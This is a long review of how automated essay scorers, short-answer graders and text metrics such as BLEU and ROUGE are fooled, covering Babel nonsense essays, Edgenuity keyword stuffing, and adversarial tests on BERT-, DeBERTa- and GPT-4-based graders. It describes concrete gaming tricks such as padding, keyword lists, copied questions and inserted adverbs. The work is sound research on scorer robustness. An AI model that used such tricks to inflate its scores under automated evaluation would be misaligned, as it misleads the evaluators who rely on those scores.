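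Criterion's existing detector used the weighted cosine familiar from document search. It compared each new essay with the question and with marked essays on that question, and flagged it if both similarities were unusually low. A newer method gave each word a weight based on how common it was in essays on this question (S) and in essays on all questions (G):

```
word weight = √( S × (1 − G) )
```

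For example, a word with S = 0.64 that never occurs in other essays has a weight of 0.8. If the word is also common elsewhere, with G = 0.75, the weight falls to 0.4. An essay with a low average weight is probably off topic.

Both methods needed marked essays on the same question, so neither could help a teacher who had just written a new question. Higgins and colleagues therefore compared each essay with its own question and 34 others, and accepted it if its own question was among the ten most similar. To detect bad-faith essays, a separate classifier used the essay's length, its similarity to the question, the share of its words that weren't in the question, the variety of its vocabulary, and signs that the student was addressing someone, such as "hello" and "thanks".

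| Method | Genuine essays wrongly flagged | Wrong-topic essays missed | Bad-faith essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with marked essays and the question | 5.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average word weight | 4.7% | 28.2% | 16.8% |
| Ranking and classifier, no marked essays | 6.8–9.6% | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Higgins and colleagues thought it worse to accuse an honest student than to miss an off-topic essay, so they accepted fairly high miss rates. They also tried a relative of latent semantic analysis, which did worse than plain word matching. They suggest that a program that treats similar words as equivalent loses a useful clue, which is whether the student used the exact words of the question.

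By the time e-rater joined the GRE, its warning flags had become better at catching the worst essays. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine for the GRE® Issue and Argument Prompts*, report that flags for repetition, irrelevance, unsuitable length and too many problems caught 96 per cent of the issue essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that human raters had scored 0. The flags sent only about 1 per cent of all issue essays and 3 per cent of all argument essays to a second person. But an essay that uses the question's words, varies its sentences and stays within the length limit will not set off any of these flags, even if it means nothing.

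### Nonsense from three keywords

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been fooling essay scorers for years. The scorers' defenders replied that an expert writer could do this but a student couldn't. So in 2014, as he recounts in *BABEL Generator*, Perelman decided to try to fool them with something less intelligent than any student. He and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or Babel, meeting weekly for four weeks.

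Babel produces an essay of about 500 words from one to three keywords. Cahill and colleagues say that nobody has described in detail how it works, but that it builds on the Dada Engine, which generates random text from grammar rules. The sentences are mostly well formed and contain the keywords or their synonyms, along with many long, rare words. *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, a post by the teacher Peter Greene on the blog Curmudgucation, quotes an essay on privacy that scored 5.4 out of 6 and begins, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, citing the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reports that MY Access gave a Babel essay the same score. MY Access is a writing tutor built on the scoring technology that business schools' admission test used as a second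 reader.

Unlike McGee's altered essays, Babel's start from the keywords alone and are content-free in the strict sense.

Perelman tested e-rater through ScoreItNow, a paid website on which students could practise the GRE essays. He made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. One essay of 1,071 words got a 0 and a warning that it was too long. The other 38 scored as follows, sorted here by the word counts that Perelman lists:

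| Words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896–946 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All the essays are equally meaningless, so the table comes close to isolating the effect of length. Doubling the length of the nonsense raised its score from 4 to 5 or 6. An argument essay with the top mark contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The site's automatic feedback on Babel essays included praise for articulating "a clear and insightful position on the issue". Perelman also cites an example of good writing being scored too low. Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automatic scoring, ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scorers, and it received only 2s and 3s.

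The experiment has limits. The practice site had no human reader, and the Babel team had designed their sentences around ETS's published account of e-rater's features. But the same approach worked on the other three scorers they could reach, including LightSide and one developed at MIT for the online course provider edX, so the fault wasn't peculiar to e-rater. They couldn't test the Intelligent Essay Assessor. Perelman says that a journalist asked Pearson's Peter Foltz to give him access, and that Foltz refused because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". ETS had let Perelman use e-rater in the past, but he says it later demanded the right to review anything he wrote about it, which he refused. Such conditions make it hard to find out how robust a commercial scorer is.

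### A detector trained on Babel

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor responded for ETS in a 2018 paper. They generated at least 1,000 Babel essays for each of 100 questions, more than 106,000 in all. The questions came from five writing tasks, including two for a graduate school test and two for a test of English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and typical word sequences, gave lower scores on three of the tasks, where many essays now got a 3. Scores didn't change on the task of comparing two sources in a test of English.

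To build the detector, the researchers matched the Babel essays with about 97,000 genuine ones that had similar e-rater scores. They described each essay by the same features e-rater uses for scoring and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether an essay comes from Babel. The classifier made no mistakes on 21,851 Babel essays and 19,409 student essays that it hadn't seen in training.

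The same features can give an essay a 5 and also expose it as nonsense because the two programs use the numbers differently. Cahill and colleagues compared Babel and genuine essays on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of values have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap. For rarity of vocabulary it was 1.00 on all five tasks, meaning that Babel's vocabulary was more exotic than any student's. For organisation and development, the two groups overlapped much more, with values between 0.26 and 0.77. A linear formula adds credit for Babel's rare words, while a decision tree can learn that no student writes like that. The outlier checks on the Intelligent Essay Assessor rest on the same reasoning.

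ETS also had to know how often the detector would flag a real student's essay. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests. Their full table adds up to 90 flagged essays, or only about one in 4,800. Their abstract reports 76, which is the figure for one of the five tasks. Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a 0 or no score, 31 a 1, and one a 2. So nearly all the false alarms were essays already at or near the bottom of the scale, and a flag normally sends an essay to a person instead of failing it.

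These results are excellent for the detector's intended job, but they don't measure how well it would recognise other nonsense, because the training and test essays came from the same generator and the same 100 questions. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that Babel essays, with their extreme prose, are easier to catch than essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text.

They also tried a more general approach, which was not part of the detector. Since the words in a Babel essay have little to do with each other, they measured semantic cohesion by averaging the cosine similarity of every pair of content words in an essay, using a fixed embedding for each word. Genuine essays averaged between 0.103 and 0.135, depending on the task, and Babel essays between 0.092 and 0.096. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the comparison of sources, where e-rater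 had continued to give Babel essays its highest marks.

Cohesion is a promising way to detect random vocabulary but not empty writing, since a page of smooth generalities about the heart would probably score high. The average also ignores word order, as a bag of words does.

ETS continued to develop the detector. In December 2023 it received a patent, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, for training a classifier on genuine essays and computer-generated nonsense.

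### The tricks that students can learn

Perelman replied in 2020 that ETS had solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student can run Babel in an examination hall. He had built it to expose the features that e-rater rewards, and a student can produce those without a computer by writing at great length and memorising long, rare words. A detector that looks for Babel's extreme vocabulary will probably miss a student who only pads an essay. He also wrote that the new version of e-rater still gave Babel's essays moderate to high scores, so ETS had added a detector without fixing the scoring formula.

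The reply is right about the detector's scope, but it is less certain how much students can gain from these tricks. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment by Bejar, Flor and others at ETS, who replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that this means only ten words in a 200-word essay. That is fair, but a student with a memorised list might only manage about that many. Length looks like the more useful trick. Ramineni and colleagues found so many good essays above e-rater's old limit of 800 words that they raised it to 1,000. On the argument task, 74 per cent of the essays between those lengths had received the top mark of 6. These students weren't necessarily padding, since able writers often write a lot, but a coach who saw the figure would advise students to write longer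 essays.

The best evidence of coaching comes from ETS's own researchers, who found that e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. As Perelman reports, they suggested that coaching schools there teach students to memorise large chunks of text. A human reader may notice that such a passage doesn't quite fit the question and lower the mark, while e-rater rewards its correct grammar and good structure. This is only one possible explanation, and ETS didn't test it directly. TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*, a tutor's account, describes a ready-made sentence claiming that something can improve our physical health, with a blank for the essay's topic. One tutor's website can't show how common the practice is, but a student could clearly use the method, and it produces fluent text that has little to do with the question.

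Perelman worries more about the effect on teaching. He argues that if a machine marks the test, teachers will have pupils inflate their prose and memorise word lists, contrary to a century of advice to write plainly. He offers less evidence for this than for the scoring errors. His clearest example of formulaic writing is a batch of essays at Brooklyn College that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. These essays date from the early 1980s, when people did the marking, so human examiners can also encourage bad habits, although these examiners noticed the pattern.

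### What a human reader can catch

ETS doesn't claim that e-rater understands essays. In *E-rater® as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, Monaghan and Bridgeman concede that "clever nonsense" can fool such a program, but they reply that this criticism assumes no human reads the essay. On the GRE, a person reads every essay, and e-rater takes the place of a second reader.

Ramineni and colleagues describe the scoring rule ETS chose. If e-rater's score is within half a point of the human one, the human score stands. If not, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. A Babel essay gains nothing under this rule, because the first reader gives it a very low mark and e-rater's 5 only brings in a second human reader. The rule requires a lot of extra reading, since ETS expected 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays to need a second reader. ETS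 chose this cautious rule partly because of the gap for Chinese test takers, and because e-rater scored African American test takers lower than human raters did on the argument essays.

According to Perelman, ETS's website described a different rule in March 2020. If the human and e-rater scores closely agreed, the final score was their average. Nonsense would still fail under this rule, but mild padding could raise a score. If the two scores could still differ by up to half a point, a student whom a human reader gave a 4 could get a 4.5 from e-rater and finish with 4.25. The gain on one essay is small, but it would go mainly to students who could afford coaching. Perelman also objected that ETS told candidates the marking emphasised critical thinking over grammar and mechanics, when half the score came from a program that didn't measure critical thinking.

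ETS has a good argument that the features are still worth measuring. Ramineni and colleagues found that e-rater's scores generally correlated more strongly than human scores with outside measures such as university grades and results on other parts of the GRE. A program that only rewarded empty padding would be unlikely to achieve this. ETS also points out that human marking has faults, such as raters whose standards drift over time. Perelman discusses Deane's argument that a student who writes fluently and correctly has more attention free for reasoning. He answers that it relies on studies in which schoolchildren wrote for 12 or 15 minutes, and that these studies, which mostly concern the demands of handwriting and spelling, reveal little about graduates typing on a computer.

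ETS and Perelman are partly arguing about different things. ETS has shown that e-rater adds useful information about essays by students who are trying to answer, as long as a person also reads them, while Perelman has shown that a score from e-rater doesn't guarantee that an essay means anything. Perelman's finding matters most where no person reads the essay, as on a practice site or in a classroom program. ETS's remedy in those settings is to have the detector return a 0. The finding also matters if a school system wants to avoid paying human readers. Australia planned to use automatic scoring for its national writing tests by 2020, but its Education Council postponed the plan indefinitely, partly at Perelman's urging.

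Even human readers catch nonsense more easily than templates. Anyone can recognise a Babel essay after reading one sentence, but a memorised paragraph may look like the writer's own work to someone who hasn't seen it before.

### Padding and nonsense on newer scorers

Newer scorers replace some or all of the hand-made features with a neural network that processes the whole text. This improves agreement with human raters, but it hasn't always fixed the oldest weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scorer they had built by further training DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, on marked essays. The scorer was "highly susceptible" to copying the text, the trick that had worked best in 2001. Pasting in a second copy of an essay after the first raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on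 a scale of 1 to 6. The network probably learned from the human marks that longer essays tend to be better, as e-rater had through regression.

A scorer that uses a large language model can do better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that marks short answers about difficult situations at work or in education, such as two friends who disagree over how to lead a group project. Models from the GPT-5 family first check whether the answer shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. An ordinary regression then weights these findings to give a mark from 1 to 5. This last step resembles e-rater's, but the features depend on what the student proposes instead of how long the words are.

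Walsh and Ivan altered 545 student answers and had the system score them again:

| Version | Average words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Answer pasted twice | 107 | 2.82 |
| Plus a sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Plus a summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Plus a stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Answer to a question on the same skill | | 2.38 |
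| Answer to a question on another skill | | 1.69 |

Copying an answer now lowered its mark, and repeating the question had practically no effect. The only addition that helped was the stock sentence, in which the student promises to be respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental. It raised the mark by a small amount, 0.17 on average, but the marks also became less spread out, which would fit a larger gain for weak answers. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and several together might raise the mark more. An answer to the wrong question on the same skill kept a fair part of its mark, so a well-prepared general answer about teamwork might still earn some credit.

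Walsh and Ivan tested only one system, and both work for the company that runs the test. The answers were much shorter than GRE essays, the test is meant mainly to give students feedback, and the study included nothing like Babel's prose. General-purpose language models used as judges can also favour long texts, so the choice of features may matter as much as the choice of model. Walsh and Ivan still recommend a separate flag for unusual answers, because their system didn't give every off-topic answer the lowest mark.

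A scorer that can process meaning may still give it the wrong weight. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) tested older essay scorers and recent language models on essays with harmful content, and found that both often gave them higher marks than ordinary argumentative essays. This failure differs from the one Babel exposed because the harmful essays were not empty, but a teacher who relied on the mark alone would miss either problem.

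## Short-answer graders and lists of keywords

E-rater can mark an essay largely on how well it is written. A short-answer question asks for a fact or an explanation in a sentence or two, and the mark depends on whether the content is right, so length, grammar and spelling are poor guides to it. In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about what pandas eat, where "Pandas eat bamboo" and the single word "bamboo" are both correct, and "Pendas are eating bambboo" should also pass.

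The simplest graders check an answer for words the teacher expects, which amounts to measuring word overlap with a very short reference. UT Austin's *Basic Question Types*, a guide to the university's course software, describes short-answer questions that the program grades against the teacher's keywords. The keywords have to match exactly, including capital letters, so a student can lose marks for capitalising the wrong letter. Exact matching can work when the whole answer is one term, but it is less suitable when the question needs an explanation, because the program still checks only for the terms.

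### The Edgenuity case

*Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade* (Low, 2020) reproduces Monica Chin's September 2020 report in The Verge about Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles. His first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform, earned 50 out of 100. The mark appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, realised that no teacher had read them. She studied the correct answers the site then displayed and concluded that the program was checking for keywords.

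From then on, Lazare answered each question with two long sentences and a list of words that might be relevant, and he got 100 on every assignment. Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) prints his answer to a question about how Constantinople's location made it rich. He wrote two sentences placing the city between two seas and on the trade routes of the time, then added the words "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

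The two sentences address the question, and a teacher would probably have given them some credit, so this answer isn't content-free. Other students described answers that were closer to empty. Two, from different high schools, pasted the question into the answer box, and one of them said this had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester. A third submitted batches of related words when he was "completely clueless", and said it worked "more often than not".

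These accounts fit the company's own description of its software, so the program was apparently working as intended. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes Edgenuity's website as saying that, on activities with keywords, an answer earns 0 per cent if it contains none and 100 per cent "if at least one keyword is included". Under this rule, a long list of words or a pasted question gets full marks if it contains a single keyword. According to The Verge, answers to other questions earned a percentage based on how many keywords they contained.

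Edgenuity didn't answer The Verge's requests for comment. In a statement to the radio programme *Here and Now*, which Curmudgucation quotes, it said its algorithms were meant to give teachers "scoring guidance", not to replace their grading. Teachers could override any mark, but Simmons and most of the students Chin interviewed said they had never seen a teacher do so, although one student had heard of others getting caught.

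How often the trick worked is less certain. Chin spoke to eight students, some anonymously because they had admitted to cheating, and students who have found a trick are more likely to have a story for a reporter. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* retells The Verge's account, so the wide coverage adds little independent evidence. Nobody in these reports submitted the same two sentences with and without the list, and some of Lazare's sentences may have earned full marks on their own. The reports also don't establish how many questions used the one-keyword rule. A developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5 per cent of the course content, which limits the trick's effect, though one student told Chin that he would have failed Algebra 2 without it.

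### What simple checks can block

Suppose a program marks the earlier exam question, how blood gets from the heart to the rest of the body, by giving one point each for "heart", "blood", "arteries" and "oxygen". The teacher could add any of three checks:

- a grammar check, which gives 0 to an answer if any of its sentences lacks a verb
- a length limit, which gives 0 to an answer of more than 12 words
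- a surplus penalty, which takes off half a point for each noun that isn't a keyword, down to a minimum of 0

The table shows the marks under the bare rule and with each check added separately.

| Answer | Bare rule | Grammar check | Length limit | Surplus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "The heart pumps blood out through the arteries" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct: "It is pumped out through the arteries" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
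| Correct fragment: "Through the arteries" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The question, copied out | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The four keywords and nothing else | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The four keywords among ten other nouns | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first correct answer, then "Oxygen veins lungs valves" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Empty: "The heart, blood, arteries and oxygen are all important" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| False: "Arteries carry oxygen and blood from the body to the heart" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

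The grammar check rejects every list, including lists like Lazare's, but it also rejects "Through the arteries", the kind of answer many honest students would give. The length limit rejects the long list, and it rejects the copied question only because that question has 13 words.

The surplus penalty works best against guessing. If a guessed noun has a probability p of being a keyword, adding it changes the mark on average by

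```
p × 1 − (1 − p) × ½
```

which is positive only when p is above one third. In the list of fourteen nouns, 4 out of 14 are hits, or 29 per cent, so the guesses cost more than they earn. But the penalty does nothing against a student who already knows the keywords. One of Chin's interviewees said that he could find the keywords or sample answers online "nine times out of ten".

With all three checks on, the empty sentence still gets 4 and the false one 3.5, while the better of the two correct sentences gets 3. Each check measures the form of an answer, and the empty and false sentences are both well formed.

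Some commercial graders mainly check form. Edovo, a learning platform for people in prison, marks open questions automatically. According to Edovo's *How do questions get scored in a course?*, the program checks for a minimum number of characters, for real words and for originality. It checks relevance only where the facility has enabled machine-learning scoring, which Edovo's *(CORRECTIONAL STAFF) How are Open Response Scores Evaluated?* describes as a premium feature. Without that feature, a fluent and original paragraph about football would apparently pass every check as an answer to a question about the heart. Edovo says that it doesn't expect perfection and that the score is meant to reflect effort and relevance, but the first three checks could be a fair measure of effort but not of relevance.

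### From random letters to shuffled answers

More advanced graders learn from answers that people have already marked, instead of using a teacher's list. Ding and colleagues tested how these graders handle meaningless text. They used a public set of ten school questions on science and English, each with between about 1,300 and 1,800 marked answers for training. The marks ran from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 3. For one question, students had to explain how pandas are like koalas and how both differ from pythons. The researchers generated 25,000 worthless answers by 25 methods, of which these are the main kinds:

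| Kind of answer | Part of an example |
|---|---|
| Random letters | "fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter" |
| Runs of letters from real answers | "nothke fothon thechaney adas eatats difear" |
| Random English words | "footage flubbed birthplace parry’s cicadas" |
| Runs of words from real answers | "environment however pythons in australia because" |
| Nouns on the topic | "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python America" |
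| A correct answer, shuffled | "bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need eat anything panda" |
| Text from GPT-2, an early language model | "So the panda has to eat bamboo to be able to consume bamboo" |

They also took runs of letters and words from a general collection of English texts, to see whether topic vocabulary made a difference.

One of the two scorers was a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, which used the length of the answer and the most frequent runs of letters and words. The other was a neural network that processed the answer word by word, using embeddings. The researchers measured agreement with human markers by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They also counted how often each scorer gave a worthless answer a score above 0.

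| | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on real answers | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Worthless answers accepted, on average | about 23% | about 47% |

The scorer that agreed better with people was also easier to fool, so a school that chose between the two by agreement would have picked the more vulnerable one. Two scorers are too few to establish a general rule.

Both scorers accepted answers built from students' own vocabulary more often than answers built from general English. The support vector machine accepted shuffled answers more often than any other kind, and the paper reports an acceptance rate of up to 60 per cent for shuffling. This is the least alarming failure, because shuffled answers contain all the right words and a lenient teacher might work out the meaning and give a mark.

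On one chemistry question, the support vector machine accepted more than 90 per cent of the random-letter answers, and the neural network did the same on the physics question. The string in the paper's title, "nswvtnvakgxpm", got full marks. Ding and colleagues traced this to the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". The scorer had learned to give credit for these pairs because they appeared in the training answers, probably in words such as "constant" and "investigation" and in the abbreviation for kilogram.

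The scorer used pairs of letters so that students who can't spell would still get the mark. "Bambboo" doesn't match "bamboo" as a word, but the two share most of their letter pairs. In earlier work by the same group, misspelling up to half of an answer had no significant effect on this kind of scorer. The same tolerance also lets the scorer accept strings that aren't words.

### Training a scorer on meaningless answers

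Ding and colleagues tried several remedies. When they removed single words and runs of letters from the support vector machine's features, it rejected all the answers of most kinds, but it also lost its tolerance for bad spelling. It still accepted some answers built from runs of words, though always under 40 per cent of them. Adding features for sentence structure improved rejection by less than two percentage points on average, and by even less for the GPT-2 answers, because their grammar is sound.

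The best remedy was adversarial training, in which bad answers are added to the training data with a mark of 0. The researchers added 1,000 at a time, and shuffled answers worked best. Training on these helped the scorer reject more of the bad test answers overall, including kinds it had not trained on, and did the least harm to its marking of real answers. This makes sense because a shuffled answer contains exactly the words of a correct one. When the same words earn high marks in some answers and 0 in others, they no longer predict the mark, and the scorer has to rely on word order. The retrained scorer was still vulnerable to bad answers.

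The researchers also tried filters that hold back suspicious answers for a teacher. One that looked for non-words worked well on the letter strings but wrongly held back about 3.6 per cent of real answers. Another used a small language model trained on the students' answers and held back any answer to which the model gave zero probability. It caught more of the nonsense but also held back more than half of the real answers, because the model gave zero probability to any word that was not in its training data.

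### Adjectives and adverbs in wrong answers

In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022), Filighera, Ochs and colleagues looked for changes that a teacher might overlook, unlike random letters, which are easy to spot. They started with wrong answers and inserted adjectives and adverbs where the grammar allowed. A student who writes "arteries usually carry blood to the heart" instead of "arteries carry blood to the heart" is still wrong.

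The researchers submitted answers to scorers built on BERT and T5, two language models much smaller than today's chatbots, to find out which adjectives and adverbs each scorer associated with correct answers. They then put those words into wrong answers, and the scorers' accuracy fell by 10 to 22 percentage points. In a separate experiment, human graders found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating.

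The likely cause is a coincidence in the training data. If students who knew the answer happened to use a certain adverb more often, the scorer would have learned to give higher scores to answers containing it. Students can't guess such words from the subject, so the words are harder to find than keywords, and finding them requires submitting many trial answers before the exam. But a student with access to a practice version could prepare the words in advance and share them with others.

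### A medical examination in 2025

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied ACTA, a grader from the US National Board of Medical Examiners. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis. ACTA computes an embedding for the student's answer and uses it to find the most similar answer that people have already marked. If that answer is similar enough, the new one gets the same mark, correct or incorrect. On real answers from medical students, ACTA scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

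The researchers then generated three kinds of answer that a student might try without knowing the diagnosis: words from the description of the patient, a ChatGPT summary of the case, and a list of the correct answer along with plausible wrong ones. The examiners' rules count such a list as incorrect. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each grader marked correct.

| Answer | ACTA | ACTA trained on all three kinds | ACTA trained on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
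|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Correct and wrong answers together | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 1 |

The original ACTA handled copied words fairly well, far better than Edgenuity's keyword rule would have. Listing several diagnoses was the most successful trick, and an earlier study by Baldwin and others at the same organisation had found an even higher success rate of 57 per cent. A list that includes the right diagnosis has a lot in common with the correct answers in ACTA's collection. Writing one also requires some knowledge, since the student has to think of the right diagnosis.

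Training on all three kinds cut every rate sharply. In real use, though, examinees will also try tricks that a grader's developers haven't thought of, so the column in which ACTA trained on only the other two kinds matters more. In that column, training on copied words and summaries reduced the success rate of lists from 43.5 to 6.7 per cent, but training on summaries and lists did not reduce the rate for copied words. Combining ACTA with four medical language models brought the rate for copied words down to 4 per cent, even though none of the models had trained on that trick. Programs generated all the bad answers, and real examinees may behave differently.

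GPT-4 did best on lists and worst on copied words, but the researchers gave it only 100 answers of each kind, so its 11 per cent may not really be worse than ACTA's 6. Its explanations for the mistakes show that, when a response contained only vague words from the case, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then marked the response correct. It also accepted a summary of a patient's symptoms, including sleepiness and weight gain, where the correct answer was "sleep study".

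## Constant captions, random answers and broken summaries under BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

Researchers use BLEU, ROUGE and the newer BERTScore to score the output of programs, whereas the graders described so far mark people's answers. They run each system on the same test items, give it one score for the whole set, and publish a ranking. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers tested these metrics on outputs that no reader would accept, such as the same caption for every video, and compared the scores with those of real systems.

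Much larger language models have overtaken those real systems, but researchers still use the metrics. Becker and colleagues' count of papers stops in 2023, but later examples are easy to find. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) uses BERTScore to assess language-model output about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it as one of several measures for descriptions of traffic scenes. *COMPASS* (2026) uses BERTScore to compare a language-model judge's output with and without retrieved documents, and describes the metric as much closer to human judgement than BLEU or ROUGE. These three papers show that the practice continues, but not how common it is.

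### One caption for every video

A captioning system writes a sentence describing a photograph or short video. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) searched the training captions for the one that scored the highest BLEU when used as the caption for every item in a test set. For MSVD, a collection of 1,970 short videos, it was "A man is playing". This caption scored 30.6 on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, while a leading captioning system of the time scored 47.9.

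They did the same for other collections, including one of everyday conversations, where the system has to write the next line:

| Test set | References per item | Sentence used for every item | Its BLEU | Strongest system listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD videos | up to 41 | "A man is playing" | 30.6 | 47.9 |
| VATEX videos | 10 | "A man is working out in front of a group of people" | 14.0 | 39.1 |
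| Flickr30k photographs | 5 | "A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building" | 12.2 | 27.1 |
| COCO photographs | 5 | "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 9.1 | 34.4 |
| DailyDialog conversations | 5 | "Where do you want to go?" | 3.8 | 6.2 |

"A man is playing" is true of some of the videos, but it tells a reader nothing about any particular one because every video gets the same caption. The MSVD result is the most striking, and the COCO sentence did much worse against its rival. The search also used the test references, which an honest team would not do, so these figures show how high an uninformative sentence can score rather than how high one would score by accident.

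### How four common words earn a BLEU of 30

BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set before computing a score, and it counts a run of words as a match if any reference for that item contains it. The counts below are invented for a set of 100 videos, but they give almost exactly the published scores. Each is the number of videos with at least one reference containing the word or phrase.

| Length of run | Videos with a match | Precision |
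|---|---|---|
| 1 word | a 100, man 70, is 95, playing 30 | 295/400 = 0.74 |
| 2 words | a man 65, man is 60, is playing 25 | 150/300 = 0.50 |
| 3 words | a man is 50, man is playing 10 | 60/200 = 0.30 |
| 4 words | a man is playing 8 | 8/100 = 0.08 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.307, although the whole caption matches a reference for only eight videos. If BLEU scored each video separately, those eight would get 1 and the other 92 would get 0, because a video with no four-word match has a p₄ of 0. The average would be 0.08. BLEU instead pools matches across all the videos, so the eight full matches give the whole set a nonzero four-word precision, and "a man is" accounts for most of the shorter matches.

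More references make each match more likely. If a phrase occurs in 5 per cent of the captions people might write for a video, the chance that at least one reference contains it is 23 per cent with five references and 88 per cent with 41. These figures assume that the captions are independent, but captions of the same video resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. More references also weaken the brevity penalty, because at least one of 41 captions is likely to be about as short as the candidate.

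The remaining cause is that BLEU counts every word equally, so the most frequent words dominate the score. Caglayan and colleagues tested this on COCO by treating one set of human captions as a system's output, which scored 19.95 against the other four sets. When they replaced every "a" with a meaningless placeholder, the score fell to 9.20. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it only to 13.63. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered the score by only about a third of a point, although it made many captions false.

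Human captions score poorly under BLEU when their writers avoid the usual phrasing. When each of the five sets of COCO captions was used in turn as the candidate, the average score was 19.5, while a trained captioning system scored 30.3 against the same references. The system had learned typical caption phrases, which people vary.

CIDEr, a simple scorer designed for captions, avoids some of this problem. It weights each run of words by tf-idf and computes the cosine similarity with the references. Since "a man is" occurs in so many captions, it gets very little weight. On MSVD, "A man is playing" scored 0.15 under CIDEr and the strong system scored 0.78. The sentence therefore got about a fifth of the system's score, compared with almost two thirds under BLEU. This comparison somewhat favours CIDEr, because the search looked for sentences that maximised BLEU, and a search aimed at CIDEr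 might have found one that scored higher. Even so, idf weighting does help against a sentence made of words that fit everything, though it couldn't separate the two answers about the heart.

### Copied questions and random answers

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) studied texts longer than captions: answers of a paragraph or more. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as how jellyfish function without brains. Each question had about 12 answers from forum users, which served as references. A public leaderboard ranked systems partly by ROUGE-L, using each answer's highest score against any of the references.

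The researchers built a system that looked up seven Wikipedia passages for each question and wrote an answer, and it topped the leaderboard. They then tried two outputs that required no knowledge of the subject. One repeated the question five times, and the other was an answer to a different question, drawn at random from the training data. They entered both on the leaderboard as "Metrics Test".

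| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | |

RAG and BART + DPR were serious systems that also looked up documents before answering. Both empty outputs beat RAG, and the copied question beat BART + DPR on the validation questions. Neither empty output beat two simpler systems that wrote answers without looking anything up, which scored 19.1 and 20.6 on the test questions.

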